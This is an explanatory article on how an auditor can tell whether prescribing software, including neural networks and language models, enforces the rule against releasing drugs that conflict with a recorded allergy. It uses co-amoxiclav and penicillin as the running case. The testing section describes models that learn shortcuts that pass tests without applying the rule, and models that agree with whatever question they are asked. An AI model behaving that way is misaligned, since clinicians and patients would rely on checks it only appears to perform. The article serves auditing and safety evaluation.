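# Auditing whether a neural network enforces a safety rule: the case of drug-allergy checking

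## The drug-allergy rule and what an auditor must show

Drug-allergy checking is a function of electronic prescribing software that compares each medicine a clinician orders with the patient's recorded allergies. If they conflict, the software warns the clinician or stops the order. Most of these systems run on databases of rules written by people, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*, a review of 69 articles by Légat, Van Laere and colleagues (2018). Researchers have begun to use neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from training on data, for parts of the job. In both cases, an order that conflicts with a recorded allergy must not go through unless an authorised person overrides the warning. An auditor, meaning anyone who must judge from outside whether the software meets this requirement, has to show that the system enforces it and that no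 order bypasses it.

### One order, step by step

A doctor orders co-amoxiclav for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The drug's name does not make it obvious that it contains a penicillin. Each tablet holds 500 mg of amoxicillin, which is a penicillin, and 125 mg of clavulanic acid, according to the UK product information in emc's *Co-amoxiclav 500mg /125 mg film-coated Tablets* (2026). The same document rules the drug out for anyone hypersensitive to any penicillin. In December 2024, a hospital in Wolverhampton gave intravenous co-amoxiclav to Margaret McNaughton, who was allergic to penicillin. Her heart stopped within 25 minutes and she died eleven days later, as the coroner Lees (2025) recorded in *Margaret McNaughton*.

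A coded check, a rule written as ordinary software, handles the order in five steps.

1. **Find the ingredients.** The check looks the product up in a table. MIMS's *Drug allergy*, which describes a commercial checking module, explains that its data break products down into molecules and assign each molecule to a chemical class. Co-amoxiclav, or its brand name Augmentin, becomes amoxicillin plus clavulanic acid.

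2. **Fetch the allergy list.** The entries have to be codes. In SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary that gives every concept a number, penicillin is 764146007. "No known allergy" has a number of its own, as SNOMED International's *Examples* show, so software can tell a patient who denied having allergies from a patient nobody asked. A sentence in a clinic letter about hives after Augmentin does nothing here unless someone codes it.

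3. **Expand each allergy.** The patient's entry names a class, so the check adds every member of the class. SNOMED International's *Enabling Clinical Decision Support* recommends classes based on chemical structure or disposition and advises against classes based on therapeutic role. Cross-reacting drugs, meaning other drugs that may set off the same reaction, are harder. The guidance concedes that nobody has properly defined how similar two drugs must be to justify an alert, and it sends implementers to an outside knowledge source.

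4. **Compare.** Amoxicillin is an ingredient of the order and a member of the penicillin class. The two conflict.

5. **Warn or block, and log.** At a hospital in Shanxi, China, the ordering software calls a rule engine whenever a physician submits an order, and the physician then cancels the order or overrides the alert. Pharmacists can see the outcome of each alert and any reason given. Zhang, Long and colleagues (2016) describe the system in *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals*; its rules cover matters such as doses and interactions, but an allergy rule could use the same machinery.

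The third step contains a clinical judgement that the code only carries out. For penicillin-allergic patients, Gloucestershire Hospitals lists all penicillins, including co-amoxiclav, as "contraindicated" and cephalosporins, a related family of antibiotics, under "caution". Another hospital switched off its cephalosporin alerts for such patients, and cephalosporins rose from 17.9% to 27.0% of its antibiotic courses, according to the review *Management of Penicillin Allergy in the Perioperative Setting*. An auditor therefore needs the hospital's own list before checking whether software enforces it. Co-amoxiclav is a good test case because every such list clearly rules it out for these patients.

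In pseudocode the whole check takes eight lines:

```
function CHECK(order, patient):
    ingredients = INGREDIENTS_OF(order.product)
    allergies   = CODED_ALLERGY_LIST(patient)
    forbidden   = allergies + CLASS_MEMBERS(allergies) + CROSS_REACTING(allergies)
    conflicts   = items found in both ingredients and forbidden
    if conflicts is empty: return RELEASE
    if an authorised person overrides: LOG(who, when, why); return RELEASE
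    return STOP
```

The requirement behind it fits into one logical sentence. Write I(o) for the ingredients of order o, and F(p) for the substances forbidden to patient p. Then, for every order o for every patient p:

Released(o) ⇒ ( I(o) ∩ F(p) = ∅ ) or LoggedOverride(o)

An order may go through only if none of its ingredients is forbidden to that patient, or if an authorised person overrode the warning and the system logged the override. The co-amoxiclav order contains amoxicillin, which is forbidden to this patient, so only a logged override may release it.

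An auditor can find faults in code this short by reading it. If a new brand of co-amoxiclav is missing from the product table, the second line returns an empty set, the fifth line finds no conflict, and the order goes through. Adding a line that stops orders for any product not in the table fixes this. The auditor can locate both the fault and the repair in specific lines of the code, but can't do this when a neural network does the checking.

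### Three claims inside "enforced and never bypassed"

The phrase packs together three claims that need separate evidence.

**An auditor must show coverage, meaning that every order reaches the check.** The hospital that Zhang and colleagues studied ran its rules in 49 inpatient departments, but its outpatient clinics ordered through another vendor's software, which was not connected to those rules. Orders written on paper charts also bypass the check. *Reducing prescribing errors*, from New Zealand's Health and Disability Commissioner, describes an 80-year-old woman with a severe penicillin allergy, which was documented in several places and on a necklace she wore. A doctor charted Augmentin for her in a hospital district that had not yet introduced electronic prescribing, and she died of the reaction.

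Certification in the United States covers less than the claim does. ONC, the federal office that runs the certification programme for health-record software, sets out the criterion in *Drug-drug, drug-allergy interaction checks for CPOE* (2024). The software must give an automatic warning before anyone completes an order, but it need not run a check when staff review a medication list or update an allergy list. If a doctor orders co-amoxiclav on Monday and a nurse enters a penicillin allergy on Tuesday, the software need not warn anyone about the order.

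**Correctness** means that the check gives the right answer on every input, including the difficult ones. One of SNOMED International's worked examples concerns a patient with a peanut allergy and acne capsules that contain peanut oil. Most drug terminologies document such inactive ingredients poorly, so a check that handles penicillins perfectly may still fail to flag the capsules.

An input here is an order together with the allergy list as it stands, and the claim does not cover whether the list is accurate. NHS England's *National patient safety alert* (2025) describes staff who typed "penicill" into an allergy search, saw only penicillamine, an unrelated drug for Wilson's disease and rheumatoid arthritis, and picked it. A three-year search of incident databases found 315 relevant reports, including one of a death. A coded check that reads "penicillamine" and releases a penicillin has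 handled that input correctly. Mrs McNaughton's hospital record said that she had no known drug allergies, while a separate web portal at the same hospital had shown her penicillin allergy since May 2023. A requirement about "recorded" allergies has to specify which record, or two auditors could disagree about whether the software failed in her case.

**Change control means that nobody can alter or disable the check unnoticed.** People change these checks frequently, often for good reason. Pharmacists at the Shanxi hospital can edit a rule or deactivate it when it fires too often. According to WorldVistA's *Local Order Checking*, VistA, the record system built for US veterans' hospitals, has a group of order checks that includes one called "No Allergy Assessment". The group is off by default, and each site decides whom to turn it on for. All of these changes are compatible with the claim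 if each one is recorded and somebody reads the record.

US certification also gives an auditor limited help here. The criterion restricts who may adjust severity levels, but only for drug-drug interaction alerts. A separate criterion covers "auditable events and tamper-resistance", and ASTP/ONC's *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart* lists it for removal, but not the allergy check. If the proposal takes effect as drafted, the programme will still require an allergy check but not the logging that could reveal tampering with it. Since September 2017, developers have met the allergy-check criterion by attesting that they conform, without a test. An auditor therefore has to gather the evidence for any of the three claims.

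Sorting individual events calls for equal care, because several quite different things can end with a penicillin-allergic patient receiving co-amoxiclav.

| What happens to the order | Name | What the check's log holds | Claim that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor writes it on paper and no software sees it | Bypass | Nothing | Coverage |
| An administrator quietly switches the check off, and the order goes through | Bypass | Nothing | Change control, and coverage with it |
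| The check examines the order and wrongly finds no conflict | Miss | An ordinary release | Correctness |
| The check warns, and the doctor overrides and gives a reason | Logged override | The warning, the name and the reason | None |
| The allergy list says penicillamine, and the check finds no conflict | Wrong record | An ordinary release | None |

The requirement allows logged overrides, so their number is a poor measure of safety. Auditors may still be tempted to use it, because overrides are by far the easiest to count and clinicians override most allergy warnings. A bypass leaves no entry in the check's log, so an auditor can find one only by comparing that log with another source, such as the pharmacy's dispensing records. A miss looks the same as a correct release until someone independently works out the right answer.

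### What a neural network is

A neural network is a large quantity of simple arithmetic. The software first turns the input into numbers: here, the text of the order and the allergy list. Each unit of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function f, for example one that replaces any negative number with zero:

output = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

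The x's are the incoming numbers. The w's and b are parameters, which people loosely call weights. Units are arranged in layers, and each layer passes its outputs to the next until the last one produces an answer. In an allergy checker, the answer might be a single number between 0 and 1, and the software might treat anything above 0.5 as a conflict.

Training sets the parameters. They start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. Developers then supply labelled examples, such as thousands of past orders that pharmacists have marked "conflict" or "no conflict". Suppose the network gives 0.3 for co-amoxiclav with a penicillin allergy, where the label is 1 (conflict). The training program calculates whether raising or lowering each parameter slightly would bring the answer closer to 1, then moves each one a small step in that direction. Repeating this many times over the whole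 set of examples produces a learned model.

No one ever writes down that amoxicillin is a penicillin. If the finished network gives the right answer for co-amoxiclav, that answer comes from all its parameters acting together, the same ones that produce its answers about aspirin and insulin. A large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, learns to predict the next piece of text in much the same way, and even a small one has billions of parameters. Many language models also pick each word partly at random from the likely candidates, so the same order can get different answers on different days. By contrast, *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (Elkhalifa, Devey and colleagues, 2026) explains that tools built on hand-written rules are inflexible and do only what their developers programmed, which also makes them easy for people to audit.

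### Three places for a model

How much this matters to an auditor depends on where the model sits.

**The model itself checks the order** against the patient's record and decides whether they conflict. *Development and Testing of a Novel Large Language Model-Based Clinical Decision Support* (2024) tested this arrangement on prescribing errors in general, using 61 error scenarios across 23 invented cases. The language model worked alone in one mode and with a junior pharmacist in the other. The study was motivated by rule-based alerts, many of which are irrelevant because they take little account of the individual patient.

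Elkhalifa and colleagues describe systems that refine allergy alerts. For example, when a doctor prescribes amoxicillin to a patient who has tolerated it since the allergy was recorded, the system suppresses the warning. If a learned model makes that decision, the model determines whether the rule applies, even if a coded check still runs underneath, because it can suppress the check's warning. Any claim that the system applies the rule correctly is then a claim about a network. Change control also becomes harder, since retraining can unintentionally change the result for co-amoxiclav.

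**The model drafts and code checks.** A language model drafts the prescription, and a coded check examines it as it would a doctor's. *Medi-Gemma* (2026) uses this design. Its rule-based safety layer includes a filter that scans the model's text for hazardous phrases and substitutes a safety alert before the clinician sees them. Scanning for phrases is cruder than comparing ingredients, because a harmless-looking sentence can recommend co-amoxiclav to a patient who is allergic to penicillin. If a proper ingredient check replaced the filter, the model's mistakes would not break the rule, provided that every draft had to pass the check before reaching the pharmacy. The auditor would then work mostly on coverage.

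**A model can supply the data for an allergy check that ordinary code performs.** ONC clarifies that US certification expects allergy checks to run only on structured data, but much of what doctors know about a patient's allergies is in letters and handwriting. Models can turn that material into codes. *An Offline Smartphone Check for Drug Interactions and Past Reactions* (2026) describes an app for rural Bangladesh that photographs a handwritten prescription, reads each medicine line, converts brand names to ingredients and looks them up against past reactions. If the app misreads a brand name, it can clear the wrong drug even when the lookup works correctly.

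Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*, tested this division of labour with treatment guidelines in place of allergy rules. A language model extracted the facts from the record and coded rules chose the path through the guideline, so identical facts always led to the same decision. On one benchmark, using the model Qwen3-8B, this arrangement reached the guideline's conclusion in 96% of cases, against 84% for the best method that left the decision to the model. But when the task was to stage lung cancer from full patient records, the stage was exactly right in only 18% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the language, even though coded rules did the final calculation. The models were small, and stronger ones would probably read the records better, but Lu and colleagues note that a rule executor is only as reliable as the facts it receives.

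For allergies, the most consequential form of this arrangement is a model that can write to the allergy list. Elkhalifa and colleagues discuss systems that would suggest downgrading a penicillin entry after the patient has taken amoxicillin without trouble. They want a clinician to explicitly sign off before any language model's summary alters an entry. After a wrong downgrade, the coded check would still run on every later co-amoxiclav order for that patient, but it would find no conflict on the list and release the order.

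## Tracing a requirement to code, and why the trace ends at a neural network

An auditor who has to show that a check gives the right answer on every input can usually start from the developers' records. Standards for critical software require developers to link each requirement to the code that fulfils it and to the tests that exercise that code, and to link each piece of code back to a requirement. Engineers call this documented link traceability. The links for the eight-line allergy check fit into a small table, but those for a neural network can be followed only as far as a file of numbers.

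### From requirement to code and back

DO-178C, the standard for software on aircraft, calls for a chain from requirements to code and tests. High-level requirements state what the software must do, and low-level requirements refine them until a programmer can write the source code without further information. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the usual link between code and requirement as a requirement number that an engineer looks up and types by hand into a comment above a function.

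Developers must document more of the chain when a failure could do more harm. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) explains that DO-178C grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would not affect safety. At level D, the second-lowest level, the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply. The first attempts to certify neural networks have relied on that exemption.

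IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sorts software into classes A, B and C, with C the most serious. For classes B and C, manufacturers must document a trace from each hazardous situation to the part of the software involved, then to the specific cause, the measure that controls the risk, and the evidence that the measure works. Where regulators treat prescribing software as a medical device, an allergy check is an obvious candidate for class C, because a patient can die if it misses an allergy.

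For the allergy check, the chain could look like this (the opening line of the pseudocode counts as line 1):

| Detailed requirement | Lines of CHECK | Test |
|---|---|---|
| R1: Resolve every ordered product into its ingredients | 2 | Augmentin gives amoxicillin and clavulanic acid |
| R2: Treat an allergy to a class as an allergy to every member and every listed cross-reacting drug | 3, 4 | A penicillin entry makes amoxicillin forbidden |
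| R3: Stop an order that contains a forbidden substance and release any other | 5, 6, 8 | Co-amoxiclav stops for a penicillin-allergic patient, and paracetamol goes through |
| R4: Release a conflicting order only after an authorised person overrides and the system logs it | 7 | After an override, co-amoxiclav goes through and the log holds the name and reason |

An auditor can use this table to find the rule in the code. For example, an auditor who doubts that the software handles combination products can go from R1 to line 2 and see that handling them depends entirely on the product table.

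Reading the table from code to requirement exposes lines that nobody can explain. Suppose the program also contained a line, left over from a trial, that released every order from intensive care unchecked. An engineer tracing that line would find no requirement to enter in the table. Aravantinos and Diehl count finding such gaps among the main uses of traceability, because code that nobody can trace may be unnecessary or do something unwanted, and a requirement without code is often one that somebody forgot to implement.

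The links also limit the work needed after a change. Suppose the hospital goes from advising caution with cephalosporins for penicillin-allergic patients to forbidding them. The team updates the list behind line 4 and repeats the tests for R2 and R3. Line 7 does not change, and the auditor can see why the override tests remain valid.

The rows above don't prove that the check is right. They would all still be in order if a new brand were missing from the product table. Aravantinos and Diehl regard traces as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument, because traces make engineers think about why a piece of code exists but don't record the reasoning in any structured form. A trace is still useful to an auditor because it shows what to read to find out whether the check is right.

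### A network with four trained numbers

A very small network is enough to show what goes wrong. It has three inputs: a is 1 if the patient has a recorded penicillin allergy and 0 otherwise, d is 1 if the ordered drug is a penicillin and 0 otherwise, and s is the patient's age in years divided by 100. Age should make no difference to the answer. The network has one unit, which computes

h = max(0, 0.9a + 1.1d − 0.4s − 1.2)

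and the software alerts when h exceeds 0.5. Training set the four numbers in the formula, and a developer chose the 0.5.

Unless a and d are both 1, the sum is negative, h is 0 and the software correctly gives no alert. If both are 1, the sum is 0.8 − 0.4s, so the alert fires for a 40-year-old (0.64) but not for an 80-year-old (0.48). It fires only if 0.8 − 0.4s > 0.5, which means s < 0.75, so the network misses the conflict for every patient aged 75 or over.

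Which number should carry the comment "R3"? The 0.9 belongs to the allergy, but an allergy alone triggers nothing. The alert depends on 0.9 and 1.1 together outweighing the −1.2, less whatever the patient's age takes away, by more than 0.5. Moving any one of these numbers by 0.1 changes where the rule holds:

| Number changed | From | To | Allergic patients for whom a penicillin order triggers the alert |
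|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | Under 75 |
| Multiplier of a | 0.9 | 0.8 | Under 50 |
| Multiplier of d | 1.1 | 1.0 | Under 50 |
| Multiplier of s | −0.4 | −0.5 | Under 60 |
| Constant | −1.2 | −1.3 | Under 50 |
| Alert threshold | 0.5 | 0.6 | Under 50 |

In a network this small, an alert reader would still notice the −0.4, since no requirement mentions age. Algebra then gives the exact point of failure, and formal verification can automate this for somewhat larger networks. But a network that reads the text of an order has no single number that multiplies age. Its parameters act on values that earlier layers have already combined from many parts of the input. Dmitriev and colleagues consider it practically impossible to map such parameters to the functions they implement, and conclude that a network cannot meet DO-178C's traceability objectives.

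The coded check, like the network, keeps much of its behaviour in data, namely the product table and the class lists. DO-178C calls such files parameter data items and requires developers to verify all the behaviour that results from their contents. Dmitriev and colleagues considered putting a network's weights in this category but rejected the idea, because the verification is practical only for small, simple sets of parameters. The product table also differs from the weights in that each row can be checked on its own. A pharmacist can check the row that breaks Augmentin into amoxicillin and clavulanic acid without looking at any other row, but nobody can tell whether the number 0.9 is right without knowing the other four.

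### One test runs all the code

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have executed. It is meant to reveal code that tests based on the requirements never reach, which may do something nobody asked for. CHECK has three exits: release without a conflict, release after an override, and stop. Executing all of them takes at least three tests, each for a clinically different situation. Structural coverage would also reveal the leftover line for intensive care, because its release would not run until somebody wrote a test with an intensive care patient.

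The tiny network needs two lines of code, one that computes h and one that compares it with 0.5. A single test with the 40-year-old runs both lines, so coverage is 100%. Stricter measures require every decision to evaluate to both true and false, which takes one more test, with a patient who has no allergy. Both tests pass, but the software still misses every conflict for patients aged 75 and over.

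A single test can also execute all of a large network's code. Dmitriev and colleagues cite an experiment in which one randomly chosen input did so. They explain that such code has hardly any branches, because the arrays of weights determine the network's behaviour. Researchers have proposed recording which units a set of tests activates instead of which lines of code it executes. This adds nothing for the tiny network, because the same two tests already switch its only unit on and off.

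Retraining removes the third benefit of a trace, the ability to judge what a change affects. Suppose the developers train again on newer orders and obtain

h = max(0, 1.3a + 1.5d − 0.8s − 1.7)

All four numbers have changed, but the software still alerts for exactly the same patients. Changing only the −1.2 to −1.3 in the original network, however, removes the alert for everyone between 50 and 74. An auditor therefore cannot use the size of a change in the weights to judge how much the behaviour has changed, and has no basis for repeating only some of the tests after any retraining.

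### What could take the place of code

Aravantinos and Diehl, who worked at the German research institute fortiss, went through the documents that DO-178C expects and looked for the nearest equivalent of each in neural network development.

| Ordinary software | Neural network |
|---|---|
| High-level requirements | The same |
| Low-level requirements and software architecture | Training data, network architecture and learning configuration |
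| Source code | Hand-written code for the network's structure, plus the weights |
| High-level tests | Validation and test data, on which nobody expects a perfect score |
| Low-level tests | None |

The learning configuration covers everything else that shapes training, such as the error measure, the random starting values and the software versions. The data, the architecture and the learning configuration together should uniquely determine the finished network.

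They give up low-level requirements because engineers use networks for problems that engineers cannot break down into steps. If engineers could write the detailed requirements for recognising a pedestrian, they could also write the program. Drug-allergy checking fits this argument only in part. Nobody can list the steps for understanding a clinic letter about hives, or for judging whether an old allergy entry still deserves a warning. But comparing ingredients with a list of forbidden substances does break down into steps, as the four requirements above show. A developer who uses a network for that comparison loses a trace from requirement to code that ordinary code would have provided.

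Aravantinos and Diehl then try to make the training data traceable. Linking every example to a broad requirement such as "recognise obstacles in urban areas" would be pointless, because every picture would get the same link. They propose an intermediate document, a domain coverage model, that divides the domain into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. Each example traces to a part, and each part to the requirement. The division is too coarse if one part has a huge number of examples, and too fine if a part has hardly any. An allergy checker might need parts for single penicillins, combination products, brand names and patients with several allergies.

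Such a model could show that the training data contain no penicillin-allergic patients over 75, which might explain the tiny network's fault. But it would show this only if someone had divided the data by age, and the requirement gives no reason to do that because age should not matter.

Aravantinos and Diehl propose tracing the weights to the engineers' decisions. Developers arrive at a network by trial and error, so each version would link to the previous one and to a score showing the improvement. This reverses the usual approach, in which a trace justifies the finished product regardless of how it was developed. They concede that a developer could cheat by delivering the last version and claiming it was the first attempt. One possible remedy is to require everyone to start from an approved simple network and grow it in small steps, but some networks improve only after several layers are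 added at once.

After SAFECOMP 2019, a computer safety conference, rejected their paper, Aravantinos and Diehl printed the anonymous reviews at the end of it. One reviewer praised the link between versions and scores but objected that tracing requirements to training data gives no confidence that the trained network will meet those requirements. The objection is correct, and it applies equally to the more elaborate schemes that followed.

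### Runway signs and lane markings

In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel built a working example to find out how far a neural network can comply with DO-178C. A camera on a taxiing aircraft feeds a network that finds airport signs. In the simplest version, the system only reads the signs out to the pilot, so a failure has little effect and level D is enough.

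They treated the training images as part of the requirements and had colleagues review them for accuracy and consistency. The final set held 500 images from a flight simulator, 30% of them for testing. They sorted the test images into folders named after the requirement each group covered, and added 50 frames from real cockpit videos. At first, the network did worse on the test data than on the validation data. They found that most failures came from too few training images for a particular condition, or from labels that marked the sign's position imprecisely. After they fixed these problems, the network's average precision exceeded the required 95%, reaching more than 99%.

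This is real traceability and it helped find real faults, but the faults were in the data. The link from requirement to weights is still missing, and Level D does not require it. A network can also meet the "above 95%" requirement because it allows some missed signs, whereas a requirement that no conflicting order ever goes through allows no misses.

Level C does require the missing link. A more demanding version of the system can automatically brake the aircraft at a sign it must not pass. In *Runway Sign Classifier*, Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues extended the data links for this version by tagging each image with airport, weather, time of day, distance and camera position. Software then generated tables showing which images covered each data requirement.

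The team also added a second network with a different architecture. Another person built it in another programming language, using images from another simulator. A monitor compares the two networks' outputs and suppresses them if they differ too much. Of the 23 objectives in the analysis, the team met 14 directly and covered four by testing the model instead of the final code. They justified the remaining five, including traceability from low-level to high-level requirements, by citing the two networks and the monitor.

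Using two independent networks lowers the risk that a single error gets through, but it doesn't restore the trace from the requirement to code, because agreement between them shows only that they gave the same answer. Two allergy checkers trained on the same pharmacists' decisions could both miss the same rare combination product. The monitor would also have to stop the order when the networks disagree, rather than suppress their output, because suppressing an allergy alert releases the drug.

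In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) started with a safety requirement and tried to trace it as far towards a neural network as they could. Their example is a car that keeps to the centre of its lane on a US highway, using a network that detects lane markings.

1. **Vehicle.** The car must stay within the safe drivable area, with a probability of failure below 10⁻⁸ per hour.
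2. **Perception.** The estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 m for more than 143 consecutive camera frames, with a probability of failure of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour.
3. **Network component.** Further requirements limit false detections, missed markings and long runs of errors.
4. **Trained model.** Its accuracy must be at least 0.889. It must find more than 91% of the markings that are there (recall), and more than 99.5% of the markings it reports must be real (precision).

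Each step has a written justification, so an auditor can find out why recall must exceed 91% and trace that figure back to the requirements for the vehicle. Some of the justifications rest on judgement. For example, a conservative calculation of how errors build up over successive frames gave a required accuracy of 0.973, but Shahbeigi and colleagues settled on 0.889 after considering other safeguards and validation results. They leave the full derivations to later work.

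The chain ends at numbers that a developer measures on test data, and nothing connects those numbers to the weights. A network can meet thresholds of this kind and still have a fault like the tiny network's. If 5% of the conflicting orders in a test set were for patients aged 75 or over, the tiny network would miss those and catch the rest, so its recall would be 95%, well above the threshold for lane markings.

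Shahbeigi and colleagues distinguish occasional errors from systematic ones, which recur every time a certain input appears. They argue that developers must eliminate systematic errors because they cannot be handled with probabilities. If testers can reproduce a failure, the team goes back through the safety process, but the testers have to find the failure first. The car also has up to 143 frames in which to recover from a mistake, while an allergy check usually runs only once per order.

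### The W-shaped process and the state of the rules

Ordinary development standards picture the work as a V, which runs down from requirements to code and up again through testing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight software, added a second V for learning. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, describe the resulting W. Developers

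- set the requirements for the learned component,
- collect, label and divide the data accordingly,
- choose the candidate architectures, the measures of success and the training environment,
- train and compare models until one performs best,
- evaluate that model on test data it has not seen,
- convert it to run on the aircraft's own hardware,
- verify that the converted version still performs as required,
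- confirm independently that the data were suitable and that everyone used them correctly, and
- verify the requirements for the whole system.

In the middle of EASA's W-shaped process, an evaluation on test data takes the place of a code review. EASA also asks for explanations of the model's behaviour and for limits on how much worse it may perform on new inputs. Christensen (2025), in *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation*, reports the criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives only by experiment and others not at all. On the data side, according to Werner (2026) in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*, EASA gives limited guidance on how to keep the trace intact from a system's operating conditions to the network.

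Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has a more basic concern, which is that the planned industry standard emphasises the development process rather than the deployed model. The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, such as expected error, sensitivity to small changes in the input and behaviour outside the intended conditions, and then to show that the deployed system meets them. It has already agreed on a method of compliance for one network, a level D function from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots.

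That industry standard, which SAE calls ARP6983 and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, calls ED-324, is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Slides from the same month, SAE and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026. By autumn 2026, EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, now due on 31 December 2026. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the first edition will cover only levels C and D because the committee has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

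EASA's rules are not final either. It published its first proposal in November 2025, and AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second would follow in 2026. According to EASA, the first sets general standards for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act, and the second will apply them to the separate fields of aviation. In September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet responded to comments on the first proposal or published the second. EASA (2026) has also released for comment a new issue of its technical guidance, which extends to advanced automation and more techniques, such as reinforcement learning.

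### What the remaining records can settle

A developer who follows all this guidance can still use the records to trace the data and their sources, the settings of each training run, the resulting model version and the tests that version passed. The ordinary code around the network is also fully traceable. An auditor can read the lines that send an order to the network and stop the order when the answer is "conflict", and can check that no other line releases an order.

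These records help most with change control. A fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file of weights, shows whether the model running in the hospital is the one the testers examined. If it isn't, the records should show who replaced it and who authorized the change. After an incident, an auditor can search the training data for similar cases.

These records are much less useful for showing that the network is correct. Suppose the tiny network had a perfect file, with every training order and its source, every setting, and every earlier version and its score. An auditor could repeat the training, get 0.9, 1.1, −0.4 and −1.2 again, and confirm that the developers had described their work accurately. The network would still miss the conflict for an 80-year-old, and the file would contain no record of this failure unless someone had tested a patient of that age.

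Even a test result applies only to the exact weights tested. Developers often round a network's weights to make it run faster on the hardware where it will be used. Rounded to whole numbers, the tiny network becomes h = max(0, a + d − 1), which ignores age and alerts for every allergic patient who is ordered a penicillin. Rounding removes a fault here, but it could introduce one in another network, so the auditor needs test results for the rounded version that the hospital runs.

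## Testing a model with prescriptions that conflict with an allergy

An auditor who cannot find the rule in a network's weights can still submit orders and compare each answer with the right one. This requires only black-box access, meaning the auditor sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its parameters. The Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that rates hospitals, tests ordinary prescribing software in a similar way, with fictional patients and orders. The auditor needs to choose orders more carefully for a neural network, because it can give the right answer without applying the rule.

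### Conflicting orders and harmless partners

The obvious test is to order co-amoxiclav for a patient with a recorded penicillin allergy. A correct model stops the order, but so does a model that stops every order. A network may also have learned a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training and test cases but differs from the intended one. For example, it might stop all penicillin orders for any patient, or all orders for patients with a penicillin allergy.

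Two harmless orders are enough to detect all of these models. One prescribes doxycycline, an antibiotic that is not a penicillin, to the same patient. The other prescribes co-amoxiclav to a patient with no known allergies.

| Model | Co-amoxiclav, penicillin allergy | Doxycycline, penicillin allergy | Co-amoxiclav, no known allergies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the rule | Stop | Release | Release |
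| Stops everything | Stop | Stop (wrong) | Stop (wrong) |
| Stops every penicillin | Stop | Release | Stop (wrong) |
| Stops every order for patients with a penicillin allergy | Stop | Stop (wrong) | Release |

*Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026) uses a set of 3,200 yes-or-no questions. It pairs each question about a drug the patient should not have with a question about another drug for the same hospital admission, so a model cannot score well by always answering yes.

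A test without harmless orders rewards models that raise too many alarms. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, April 2026) tested five models on 100 prescriptions containing 270 known problems. Kimi K2 found 70.4% of the problems, and GPT-4o-mini came last with 45.2%. The pharmacists who marked the answers noted false findings but left them out of the main score, so a model that listed every conceivable problem would have scored 100%. The study also barely tests allergy checking, because only two of the 270 problems concerned allergies, and both were about missing records of an allergy test.

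*Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) includes a count of false alarms. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working alone, found 51% of 91 errors planted in 40 case descriptions, but only 35% of the problems it reported were among the planted ones. A hospital using such a checker would get roughly two false alarms for every correct alert.

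### Changes that should not change the answer

The auditor then varies details that have no bearing on whether the drug conflicts with the allergy. For the co-amoxiclav order, a reasonable set might be:

| What varies | Versions |
|---|---|
| Name of the drug | Co-amoxiclav; Augmentin; amoxicillin with clavulanic acid |
| Place of the allergy in the record | First line; halfway through; last line |
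| Form of the allergy | Coded entry; a sentence in a letter about hives after Augmentin |
| Wording of the question | "Does this order conflict with a recorded allergy?"; "Can the pharmacy release this order?" |
| Patient's age | 40; 80 |

The combinations make 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 72 versions of the conflicting order. Each version has two harmless partners, so the set has 216 orders.

The two questions have opposite correct answers, "yes" and "no", so a model that tends to agree with whatever it is asked will fail one of them. The sentence about hives belongs in the set only if letters count as part of the record under the requirement, which the auditor has to settle beforehand. The test uses two ages because the tiny network in the previous section catches the conflict at 40 and misses it at 80. An auditor who had never seen that network might not have thought to vary the age. A behavioural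 test can expose only the shortcuts that its orders happen to trigger. The number of passes needed to justify the word "never" is a separate, statistical question.

The auditor should look at which versions fail as well as how many. Suppose a model fails only when the order says Augmentin and the allergy is in a letter halfway through the record. It gets 68 of the 72 conflicting orders right (94%), but it would miss the conflict for every real patient whose order and record fit this pattern.

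For the brand-name versions, an auditor can draw on RABBITS, a dataset that Gallifant and colleagues released in 2024 to test whether language models treat a brand name and a generic name as the same drug. *Zero-Shot ATC Coding with Large Language Models for Clinical Assessments* (2024) reports that RABBITS provides 3,680 expert-checked pairs of product names and drug-class codes. The paper also tests models on 200 prescription notes from Ontario, one of which contains the misspelling "microlax miroenema". An auditor could reasonably add a misspelt Augmentin to the test set.

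Brand names matter even more if a model also drafts the orders, because the name it uses can depend on who is asking. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), an audit of the mental health treatments that language models recommend, found that answers mentioning the antidepressant sertraline used its brand name, Zoloft, in 16.5% of replies to clinicians and 35.3% of replies to patients. Testing a checker only on generic names would therefore cover drafts prompted by patients less well than those prompted by clinicians.

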